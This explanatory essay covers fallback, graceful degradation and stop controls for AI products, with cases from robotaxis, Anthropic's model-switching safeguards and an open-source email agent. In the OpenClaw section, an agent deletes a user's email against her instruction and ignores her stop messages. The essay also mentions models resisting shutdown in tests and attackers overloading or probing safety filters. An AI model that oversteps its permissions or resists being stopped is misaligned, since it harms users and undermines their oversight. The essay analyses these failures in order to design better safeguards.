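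Riders could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and some stayed inside for nearly two hours. One man told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that his car had stopped in the middle of a ring road while trucks sped past on both sides. The in-car emergency line repeatedly disconnected. A customer service agent he reached by phone promised to send a specialist, but after nearly an hour he gave up and called the police. A woman on an elevated road waited an hour and a half for help before passing traffic officers rescued her, and Baidu charged her the full fare.

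Police said nobody was hurt, but these riders were stopped on a fast road where neither staying in the car nor getting out was safe. Waymo tells riders in a car that cannot proceed to stay seated with their belts fastened, and leaves it to their judgment whether to get out. That is sensible advice at a city junction, but riders on an elevated road depend on someone arriving to keep them safe.

Sending a crew to move a stopped car takes far longer than getting an answer from a remote agent. If a company had ten crews and each needed half an hour per car, clearing 100 cars would take five hours. A company with a large fleet therefore needs a way for a failed car to get itself off the road, such as a separate, simpler controller that can still steer and brake, as in fail-operational design.

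A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide, Gioino (2026) reported in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. The suspension kept companies from enlarging their fleets or entering new cities.

### Should a car stop when it is unsure?

The usual argument for stopping is that it lowers the risk of a crash. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and a car whose software has misread the scene is most dangerous while moving. A few minutes' delay is worth accepting to avoid a death. The Cruise case supports this argument, because the woman suffered the second part of her injuries when the car moved and should have waited. Caution also seems compatible with a good overall safety record. Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, though that figure covers all of its driving and does not isolate the effect of stopping.

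Other vehicles can still hit a stopped car, and how likely this is depends mostly on the road. A car that stops at a junction where traffic is crawling is mainly a nuisance, but stopping on Wuhan's ring road put the people inside in serious danger.

The ambulance case shows a different weakness, which is that crash records don't include a patient who waited 40 minutes longer because a car was in the way. A company that judges its stopping policy by crashes will therefore underestimate the harm the policy causes. The harm also grows faster than the number of cars. One taxi waiting at a dark traffic light delays a few drivers, who can steer around it, but several can block the junction, which can trap the cars behind them and prevent a recovery crew from getting through.

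Many of the stops in San Francisco ended with the car driving on, but that doesn't quite show that most were false stops. Some of those cars moved only after a person had checked the junction, and nobody knows how many would have made a mistake without the check. The 7,000 crossings are better evidence that the cars could usually cope, but the figure comes from Waymo, which has not published how many of them needed confirmation.

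A car can also do more than proceed or stop where it is. If it can't read a signal reliably, it can wait before the junction instead of inside it, or turn into a side street and stop there. Designers can require these alternatives when the car hasn't hit anything and its sensors still work. Stopping on the spot is easiest to justify after a collision and hardest to justify on a fast road with a clear shoulder. The deer strike remains a difficult case, because a car that has lost its sensors can't detect whether the shoulder is clear.

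### Cars that did not stop, or did not stay stopped

By late 2026, regulators were also dealing with driverless cars that kept going when they should have stopped. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The motor vehicle department called their repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In another case, police were driving slowly across the freeway to hold traffic back, and a Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to get past them.

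Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide and issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. At the end of November it had not finished a fix for the closed-lane problem, so its cars stayed off freeways. Keeping cars off a type of road is a blunt measure, but it takes effect before a car is stuck between a barrier and moving traffic with no good way to stop.

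The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo completed a software update on November 6.

The car apparently went ahead once it could no longer see the person who had stopped it. Koopman found a similar weakness in the Cruise car, which lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away and acted as if she were gone. A car that an officer has stopped should treat the absence of a signal as a sign of danger, as under the Metropolitan Railway's detonator rule, and stay stopped until the officer or remote staff who can see the scene clearly signal it to go. It will sometimes wait for an officer who has left,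 so here too somebody must answer its request.

### Rules for emergency scenes

Police and firefighters have to deal with both faults, since a car may drive into an emergency scene or stop there and fail to leave. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the industry in July 2026 about a pattern of such cases, in which cars had blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes his judgment that this inability to respond "represents a functional insufficiency", the term Koopman had used for the Cruise crash. Morrison also rejected the defense that emergency scenes are too unusual to plan for. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* quotes him as writing that they "are not rare or extreme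 'edge cases.'"

NHTSA described the letter as a call to action and asked developers for solutions without prescribing one. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety law for automated vehicles, although a bill was in draft.

California has gone further with a state law, AB 1777, that governs how driverless cars and first responders interact at emergency scenes. San Francisco officials told Waymo in March 2026 that they expected it to comply with the law's protocols and with emergency geofences, which are digital boundaries around areas that cars should avoid.

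A geofence works best on cars that have not yet entered the area. At 5:32 p.m. during the blackout, and again at 5:37, the city sent companies a message to avoid the area around a fire. A Waymo still blocked a fire crew's route, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was on hold trying to get it moved. When a car is already stuck, the emergency services need a phone line that somebody answers or a way to move the car themselves. Firefighters can already move a car once the company releases control to them, but doing so takes them away from the fire. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance", and Waymo's representatives accepted that the company relied on responders too much.

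SFMTA wants the state to require every company to have an emergency plan that grows with its fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies on the plan and test it with them in tabletop exercises and, where a city asks, on the road. They would also have to disclose where and for how long their cars had stopped. This disclosure matters most for the other requirements, because a city cannot judge whether a plan would have kept an ambulance moving unless it knows where the cars stopped.

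## Fallback and graceful degradation: what runs when the main system cannot

Most AI products can keep doing part of their job when the main system fails, although a driverless taxi that cannot continue has to stop somewhere. An email assistant whose model is unavailable can still show the inbox and let the user write replies. Designers have to decide which functions to keep, what should take over the others, and what should trigger the switch.

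### How a fallback differs from trying again

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (Jacob Gabrielson, 2019) describes four ways a computer service can handle a failure. It can retry the same operation. It can retry proactively, sending several requests at once and using the first answer that arrives. It can fail over to another copy of the same system. Or it can fall back, which means using a different mechanism to reach the same result.

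Retrying helps when the fault is brief, such as a lost network message. Failover helps when one copy of the system breaks, but it needs redundancy, meaning spare copies. Neither helps much when a chatbot misinterprets a question about medication, because a retry or a spare copy uses the same model and will probably misinterpret it too. A fallback might do better because it works differently, for example by showing the manufacturer's leaflet.

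A product can degrade gracefully without a fallback. For example, a translation app might stop speaking aloud but still show text. If it then loses access to its model and looks up words in a dictionary stored on the phone, the dictionary is a fallback.

### The usual steps down

The table shows the usual steps for an assistant that reads, files and answers a user's email.

| Step | What the assistant still does | When this step helps | What the user loses |
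|---|---|---|---|
| Full function | Sorts mail and sends replies by itself | Nothing is wrong | Nothing |
| Read-only or suggestion-only | Summarizes mail and drafts replies for the user to send | The model works but may act wrongly | Time |
| Simpler model | Drafts shorter, plainer replies | The main model is down or overloaded | Quality, perhaps without noticing |
| Fixed rules or plain search | Sorts by sender and finds messages by keyword | No model is available or trustworthy | Summaries and drafts |
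| Human help | Passes urgent problems to support staff | The problem needs judgment | Speed and some privacy |
| Off | Nothing, though the ordinary inbox still works | The assistant is doing harm | All of its help |

A product does not have to take these steps in order. Suggestion-only mode is useless when the model is down. If a malicious email has tricked the model into forwarding private messages, a simpler model may fall for the same trick, so the product should first remove the assistant's ability to send.

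The agent program has to enforce that limit, because a model that has only been told not to send can still output a request to send. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a proposed set of controls for agents, does this for a healthcare assistant by giving it read-only access to patient records, so it can analyze records but not change them.

Turning the AI off while the rest of the product keeps running also takes planning. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a design pattern called *AI Mode Switcher* that lets users do this, and warns that the result then depends on the quality of the parts without AI. For example, if an email company has neglected its keyword search because everyone uses the assistant, users will be left with a poor search tool when the assistant goes down.

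### How a product decides to step down

Some triggers are easy to define. For example, the agent program can switch to a simpler model if the main one does not reply within ten seconds. CSIRO also suggests a built-in guard that lets the AI run only under preset conditions, such as when the subject is one it is competent in. It is harder to decide what to do when the model has replied but may be wrong.

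Chow's rule (1970) compares the penalty for a mistake with the penalty for handing over. Let the penalty be 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for handing over. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*. This is lower than *c* when *p* is above 1 − *c*, so the product should hand over when the model's confidence falls below 1 − *c*.

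Suppose an assistant buys train tickets, and a wrong ticket costs the user £50. Asking the user first costs about £10, because the fare may rise before they reply. The cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of an error, *c*, is therefore 0.2, so the assistant should buy only if it is more than 80 percent sure. If it is 70 percent sure which day the user meant by "next Friday", buying costs £15 on average, so it should ask. If it is 90 percent sure, buying costs £5 on average, so it should buy.

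For a non-refundable £500 flight, the same £10 check gives a confidence threshold of 98 percent. A single threshold would therefore be wrong for most tasks. The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of handing over vary from case to case.

The cost of handing over also rises when helpers are overloaded, as Waymo's remote staff were during the San Francisco blackout. If a long wait raises the cost of checking a train ticket to £30, the threshold drops to 40 percent. When there are only two possible answers, the likelier one is right at least half the time. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) notes that a system following this rule therefore never hands over once doing so costs half as much as an error. A busy help desk can thus lead the system to guess, which is tolerable for train tickets. Where an error could kill someone, even a long wait is minor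 by comparison, so the threshold should hardly move.

Jiang also describes language-model tests with the same trade-off. A correct answer earns one point and declining to answer earns none. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

The rule's main weakness is that it relies on the confidence figure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, explains that the rule assumes true probabilities and is not appropriate when the scores are estimated from data, as they are in practice. If the ticket assistant reports 90 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time, it will keep buying when it should ask. The survey favors setting the threshold from measured error rates.

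They also distinguish ambiguity, where the available information does not settle the answer, from novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. A model can give a wrong answer to a novel input with high confidence. A separate filter that checks inputs before they reach the model may catch novel inputs that its confidence score does not flag.

Even a good threshold can make a product switch back and forth between the main system and its fallback. Microsoft lists both frequent, noticeable fallbacks and fallbacks that come too late to help as common pitfalls. A designer can reduce the switching by requiring stronger evidence to return to the main system than to leave it.

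### A simple controller behind a complex one

Chow's rule needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be right. An arrangement called Simplex works without one by checking what the complex system is about to do and keeping a simpler, verified system ready to take over. Engineers also call this runtime assurance because the checks happen while the product is running.

Lui Sha, the computer scientist who developed Simplex, explains it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. Engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot prove correct and a slow one that they can. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or remove items. It also sets a time limit and checks that the finished list is in order. If the fast program misses the limit or fails the check, the slow one sorts the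 list, so the final list is correct whatever faults the fast program has.

A command to a moving machine is harder to check than a sorted list. In Sha's solution, the system checks whether the command would keep the machine within the range of conditions that the simple controller can handle. It rejects any command that might take the machine outside that range and allows all others, without deciding whether they are the best commands.

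An AI thermostat could work this way, with an ordinary thermostat as a backup that must keep the house above 12 °C. Suppose that in a hard frost the house loses two degrees an hour and the boiler needs an hour to warm up. The ordinary thermostat then has to take over at 14 °C, because the house will lose another two degrees while the boiler warms up. Above 14 °C, the AI can try whatever saves the most fuel.

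Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and efficient, and its secondary software uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within limits that the secondary software can handle.

Sha sets three conditions. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the switch between them, the simple part must run in time, and it must work despite every fault the designers have planned for. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that separating the controllers on a diagram does not make them independent, and tells engineers to check for shared sensors, power, processors, communication and memory. If both thermostats read the same broken sensor, the house will freeze even after the simple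 one takes over.

The check can be quick. In tests with a mobile robot, the switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). The larger drawback is that the complex controller may act only where engineers have proved that a simple one can recover. Jäger and colleagues enlarge that area by choosing among several simple controllers.

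Simplex fits language models less well. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts the idea to changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems, but describes its checks on meaning as only probabilistic. An email has no numeric limit like 12 °C that would show whether its wording is acceptable. The agent program can verify that the recipient is in the user's contacts or that a payment is under £100, but it can't reliably test whether a message to a grieving friend is tactful. Suggestion-only mode is the better protection for such messages.

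### When another model answers

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of two models it soon had to withdraw temporarily. The company considered the model capable enough to help people carry out serious cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, so it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. If a classifier flags a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, a weaker model answers instead.

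At launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the switch happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and argued that an answer from Opus is far better for users than a refusal. Fable is still working when this fallback starts and could answer, but Anthropic has decided that it should not. Opus is the safer choice because it is less capable.

The classifiers also catch many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway. This follows the logic of Chow's rule. Switching to Opus does little harm if it can answer well, while missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic, so even slight suspicion justifies a switch.

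Fallback can disadvantage some users, however. Fable launched with almost all biology blocked, which affected people asking about lab results or symptoms as well as professional biologists. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent that August, although virology, toxicology and drug design still went to a weaker model.

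According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until they change it back. If they do, it may switch again because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so a document that someone else wrote can trigger the switch.

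Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model. Developers who build products on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, their product receives a reason for the stop but no answer to show the user.

### Whether to tell the user

Anthropic at first hid one of Fable's safeguards, which applied to requests for help in developing advanced AI. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would not switch to another model (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). Fable would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

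AI researchers objected, and the day after the launch Anthropic said it would make these safeguards visible too and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Someone who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately weak cannot discount it or take the question elsewhere. A student whose program runs badly as a result might spend days looking for their own mistake. Hidden changes also undermine testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable or a lesser model had answered them, so ordinary users have little chance of noticing.

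Hiding a switch to a fallback model has some practical advantages. WinBuzzer (2026) notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may flag more harmless requests while the classifiers improve. An attacker who sees every switch can keep rewording a request until none occurs. But a product can tell users which model answered without revealing which words triggered the switch. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks, so people with innocent questions sometimes pay for a refusal.

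Microsoft suggests considering a notification when users can detect the fallback, especially if the stakes are high. The case for a notification is at least as strong when users cannot detect the change but it affects how much they should trust the answer, because they have no other way to find out.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

In his essay, Gabrielson argues that fallbacks often make failures worse, and says that Amazon almost never uses them. His main example is an outage around 2001, after Amazon's website began showing a shipping speed for each product.

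The shipping speeds on Amazon's website came from a database that could not keep up with the site's traffic, so each web server used a cache, a nearby store of recent answers. As a fallback, a server would query the database directly if its cache failed. This worked for months, until the caches all failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up and took the whole website down. Amazon's warehouses relied on the same database, so they stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would still have seen pages, but with no shipping speeds.

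The engineers could not easily have found this fault in a test, because it appeared only when many machines failed together. A fault in rarely used code can go unnoticed for years, and by then the people who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works. The fallback also added load when the system could least handle it.

When an AI company's large model fails, sending everyone to a small one could cause a second outage. If the small model's servers can handle only a tenth of the traffic, they will fail too, and the people who normally use that model will lose it. A fallback that works can also hide a fault in the main system for weeks, because nobody complains while the small model is answering. Amazon monitors how often its services retry and alerts staff when the rate is high, and AI companies could do the same for fallbacks.

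Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable, or to send data ahead so that a brief interruption does no harm. For example, it gives its cloud servers access credentials that stay valid for many hours. Similarly, a heated bed could receive the whole night's temperature schedule at bedtime and then run without the cloud until morning.

A more reliable main system can still fail. The essay recommends Amazon's DynamoDB as a highly available database, but the October 2025 outage that left Eight Sleep's beds stuck began in DynamoDB. Amazon also accepts that some fallbacks are necessary outside computing. When an airport's display boards fail, staff have to write flight times on whiteboards, even if this works badly, because passengers still need to find their gates. A household needs its heating just as much during a hard frost.

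The argument is also mainly about availability. A fallback for a shopping site has to produce nearly the same result as the main system, which makes it complicated. A safety fallback can be simpler because it only has to keep the product in a safe state, which an ordinary thermostat can do without contacting a server.

Running a fallback regularly can solve the problem of untested code, and Amazon recommends this for any fallback that a service needs. Opus 4.8 meets this standard better than most fallbacks because people also use it as a standalone product. An email company could send 1 percent of everyday requests to its simpler model, and a bed could switch to direct phone control for a few minutes every week. Amazon would use the term "failover" for a system that runs both methods continuously, but it gives the user the same protection.

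Amazon's objections therefore apply most strongly to a complicated fallback that shares servers or data with the main system, and much less to a simple one that runs on the device and is used regularly.

### Why two 99 percent systems rarely make 99.99

The usual argument for a second system is that both will rarely be down at the same time. If each works 99 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together for 1 percent of 1 percent of the time, or 0.01 percent. This reduces expected downtime from about 88 hours a year to 53 minutes.

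A common-cause failure, which disables both systems at once, can erase most of this gain. Suppose the main model and the fallback run on the same cloud service, and that service causes half of each system's downtime. Both are then down together at least 0.5 percent of the time. The table shows the effect of different amounts of shared downtime, assuming the rest is independent.

| Share of each system's downtime with a common cause | At least one system works | Both down, per year |
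|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| One tenth | 99.89% | 9.5 hours |
| Half | 99.50% | 44 hours |
| All | 99.00% | 88 hours |

If a main system and its fallback are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. If even a tenth of their outages are shared, that downtime is more than ten times as long. If the systems are fully independent but the switch between them fails one time in twenty, the user has neither system for about five hours a year. This is another reason to use the fallback regularly, since doing so also tests the switch.

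Amazon tries to limit shared causes of failure by dividing its cloud into zones with separate power, networks and software, and by not changing several zones at the same time. Products in different zones can still fail together if they depend on the same service outside those zones, such as a login or payment system.

A fallback that uses the same model as the main assistant can also be available but wrong. Both may misread the same medicine label, even if they run on different clouds. Nuclear engineers have faced this problem in digital control systems. According to *GURU* (2026), their main concern about common-cause failures is software faults present in every identical copy, and the established defense is to use different designs.

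However, a company that splits its budget between two different complex systems may end up with two poor ones. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's summary of an earlier paper by Sha, explains that diversity can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple and reliable core matters more. A second large model from another developer would protect against an outage at the first developer, but it may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. For the medicine label, a plain search of an official drug database is probably the better fallback.

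### When the safety filter fails

Many chatbots depend on a filter that checks requests and answers for harmful content. If the filter fails while the model still works, the product can keep answering without it (failing open) or refuse to answer (failing closed).

Microsoft's *Content filtering*, documentation for its Azure OpenAI Service from the period of GPT-4o, describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or takes too long, the request still goes through, and the response includes an error message saying it was not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message. Developers can then decide whether to use the unfiltered response, but if they forget to check, their product will use it by default.

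When a chatbot's safety filter fails, the argument for continuing to answer is that most requests are harmless. Suppose the chatbot receives a million requests an hour and the filter normally blocks one in 10,000. Running for an hour without the filter would let through 100 harmful exchanges, while refusing everything would turn away 999,900 harmless ones, so refusing is better only if one harmful exchange is about 10,000 times as bad as one needless refusal. Swearing is hardly that bad, but instructions for making a dangerous virus are. A toy that talks to small children should also refuse, since they can wait and may believe whatever it tells them.

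The calculation assumes that people ask for the same things whether or not the filter is working. An attacker who learns that the filter fails open may try to overload it, like the burglar who cuts the power to a smart lock. Even an outage of a few hours would then attract the requests the filter is meant to block.

An operator can often avoid both extremes by running a reduced service. A company with Anthropic's arrangement could send every request to the weaker model while its classifiers are down, as long as the weaker model's safeguards do not depend on the same servers. An email agent could keep drafting but stop sending. A general chatbot could use a simple list of blocked terms and refuse to discuss the most dangerous subjects, although the list will miss anything phrased unexpectedly.

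Choosing between an unfiltered answer and a refusal is hardest when a user writes about suicide while the self-harm filter is down. The answer might encourage them, and a blank refusal might leave them without support. The product should instead show a short message that a person wrote in advance, with a crisis line number and advice to call emergency services if the danger is immediate. The message should be stored in the app so that it appears even if the model and the filter have both failed.

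## The stop control: how a person halts a product and who may use it

A product can switch to a fallback by itself only if it detects a problem. If it doesn't detect the problem, a person has to notice it and halt the product, so they need a control that works whatever the product is doing.

### What an emergency stop has to do

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850, sets the rules for the red stop buttons on factory machines. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action. The stop must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without interfering with other protection, such as putting out a fire or releasing a trapped person.

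The stop stays in force until somebody deliberately resets it, and until then no start command affects the halted operations. The reset only permits a restart and must not start the machine. The machine's instructions must also tell people to inspect the machine before resetting the stop.

ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering the consequences, which matters especially for untrained users. If an abrupt halt would be dangerous, the designer has to make the button start a safe shutdown sequence, like the one for the robot carrying a hot pan.

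By default, one stop button halts the whole machine. Designers may divide a machine into sections, each with its own button, but people must be able to tell which section each button controls. A household assistant also needs to make clear what "off" stops, since a user who presses it may not know whether it halts the oven, the assistant or both.

ISO 13850 applies to machinery, so the maker of an email assistant does not have to follow it. It also excludes machines that an emergency stop would not make safer. But its requirements are a good way to judge the chat window, which is the control most users of AI agents have.

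### A chat message as a stop control

When someone sends the message "stop", the agent program can pass it to the model as more text to consider along with the rest of the conversation, or it can recognize the message as a command and end the task without involving the model. Only the second is an out-of-band stop, although both look the same on a phone.

| ISO 13850 requirement | Message that the model reads | Command that the agent program recognizes |
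|---|---|---|
| A single action triggers it | Yes, but the model may misinterpret it | Yes, if the user knows the right words |
| It works at all times | Only when the model next reads its messages | Only while the phone, the network and the program work |
| It overrides everything else | No, the model weighs it against other instructions | It ends the task, but perhaps not other programs the task started |
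| It stays in force until a reset | No, the model may lose or disregard it later | Only if the program also refuses new work |
| Users need not consider the consequences | No, the model decides where to halt | Only if the designers have planned where to halt |

### The inbox that an agent kept clearing

OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Bengio and colleagues describe it and its offshoots as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. In a well-documented case in February 2026, a chat message failed to stop OpenClaw.

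Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems act as people intend. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and had tried it for weeks on a "toy" inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced Yue's account on his blog and described her screenshot. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's running programs.

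Yue blamed compaction, a step in which OpenClaw summarizes the older parts of a conversation. It does this when the conversation approaches the limit of the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. Yue's large inbox filled the window, and she said that her instruction to wait for her approval disappeared in the compaction. Without it, the agent still had a clean-up task but no instruction to ask first. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when Yue gave it this inbox.

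Yue's explanation is probably right, though she was not certain of it. She had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and told one commenter that she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent later replied that it remembered her rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because she had just restated the rule in her question.

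Reports of how much email the agent deleted range from none to the whole inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an agent that "attempted to delete" emails, while according to the Tom's Hardware headline, it wiped the inbox. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, gives a figure of more than 200, but also writes that the agent recognized its error and stopped, which contradicts Yue's account. The best evidence is the agent's message to Yue that it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails", quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, though this is a model's description of its work and not a count.

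Archiving an email does not delete it, and Gmail keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, so Yue could probably recover most of what she lost. Her problem would have been much worse if the agent had been sending emails.

### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" did not work

Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued. Yue's stop messages were at most a few minutes old, and the agent program could have acted on them without the model.

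According to PC Gamer, a reply to Yue's post claimed that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. Yue had used the word only in longer phrases. The program's code supports the claim. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change made after the incident, shows that the earlier version recognized the command "/stop" and six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. Capitalization did not matter, but the word had to be the entire message, without punctuation, so "stop!" would also have failed.

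None of Yue's messages matched the stop command, so the program treated them as ordinary text for the model. It is unclear whether the model read them and carried on, or had not yet received them. Someone watching their email disappear has no reason to suspect that adding the product's name to "stop" will keep the command from working. PC Gamer nonetheless found it odd that Yue never tried "stop" by itself, and wondered whether the episode was real.

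A test version dated February 24, the day after Yue's post, accepted many more stop phrases and ignored punctuation at the end of a message. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) list "stop openclaw", "please stop" and stop words in languages such as Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. An early draft of the change still treated "do not do that" as ordinary text, but the release made it a stop command, so all three of Yue's messages would now work. The matching phrases leave little doubt that the change is connected to her post, though the notes do not mention her.

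A longer list of stop phrases still has gaps, such as "stop deleting my emails". The program is right to match only whole messages, because an ordinary instruction like "stop sending me the weekly summary" should not abort whatever else the agent is doing. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, adds "halt" and drops "wait", which people also use when they only want to add something.

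By default, the program passes an unlisted phrase to the model at the model's next step. Users can also set messages to wait until the current task ends, but then "stop deleting my emails" would reach the model only after it had deleted the last email. A third setting makes any new message abort the task. This would have saved Yue's inbox, but a user who only wanted to add a detail would lose the work in progress.

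With a stop button, a user doesn't need to know which words will halt the agent. OpenClaw's own browser page has one, but Yue was using another company's chat app. Some chat apps let a program attach buttons to its messages, so an agent could begin each long task by sending a message with a stop button.

### Stops that do not need the model

Yue's instruction to wait and her orders to stop were weak for the same reason: both relied on a model to read and follow them. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of the program's maintainers, advises users to put lasting rules in files, which survive compaction. That would have helped with the lost instruction, but the guide also warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and that real safety requires limiting what the agent's tools can do.

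People usually want to stop an agent because the model has gone wrong, so a stop control that needs the model to work properly is likely to fail when they use it. The model may respond slowly, misunderstand the message, or be following instructions that somebody hid in an email. Tests have also found that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down, but the ordinary faults are reason enough not to rely on the model.

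Perez draws the same conclusion from research on shutdown and calls for outside layers of control that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. He distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorizations, from soft stops, which remove its permissions or tools. A soft stop could prevent an email agent from deleting or sending messages but let it keep reading them, so that it could still report what it had done.

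Yue could probably have used Google's settings on her phone to remove the agent's access to her Gmail account. Few people would think of this while their email was disappearing, or find the right page in time. A product should let the user remove an agent's access with a single button.

A stop can also depend partly on the model. OpenClaw's "/stop" command ends the current task, clears queued messages, halts any additional agents the task started and reports how many agents it stopped. But an agent can also leave ordinary programs running in the background, and OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end them. A complete stop would end these programs as well, or at least list them so the user knows what is still running.

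Users may not know how much a stop covers. All Things How, a how-to site, notes that people confuse "/stop" with a separate command that shuts down the Gateway, the part of the agent program that connects it to chat apps. The program can still accept new work after "/stop", but shutting down the Gateway takes the program offline.

OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. This is convenient after a power cut, but a task that a user stopped should stay stopped, as ISO 13850 requires of machines. The program therefore has to record why each task ended.

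### The case for letting anyone stop a product

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the AI system. Where a stop was feasible but did not happen, cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while cases involving harms such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked the legal authority. The classification depends on the accuracy of the models and the news reports they used, but it suggests that many devices and agents lack a usable stop control.

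The strongest reason to let anyone use a stop control is that the person who notices the danger may be the only one there. In a fatal accident near Boston, shortly before five in the morning, an escalator's steps caught a man at the bottom, and his shirt began tightening around his throat. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, while others passed on the staircase alongside. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee pressed the stop button at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

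A button reserved for staff would have been useless during those twenty minutes. But the riders were allowed to press this one, and it was marked as the law requires. Letting everyone stop a machine is therefore not enough, because the button also has to be where people look when something goes wrong.

In Perez's scenario, the child beside the overheating oven might well think to act but has no account. Any control that requires a login, a paired phone or a registered voice excludes children, guests and neighbors, who are often the people closest to the danger.

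### The case against, and who may restart

A stop control that anyone can use is easy to misuse. Someone could halt a driverless taxi to harass the passenger, or turn off a neighbor's heating as a prank. Even a well-meant stop can do harm if it is sudden, as when an escalator stops and its riders fall.

The agent that obeyed a stranger seems to be the clearest argument for checking who is asking. Anyone can copy a display name, as the stranger did, so an agent program should check the account identifier that the chat service assigns. According to All Things How, OpenClaw ignores stop commands from senders not on the owner's list. This keeps out impostors, but the program would also ignore a stop command from a husband who sees his wife's inbox emptying on the computer at home, unless she has added him to the list.

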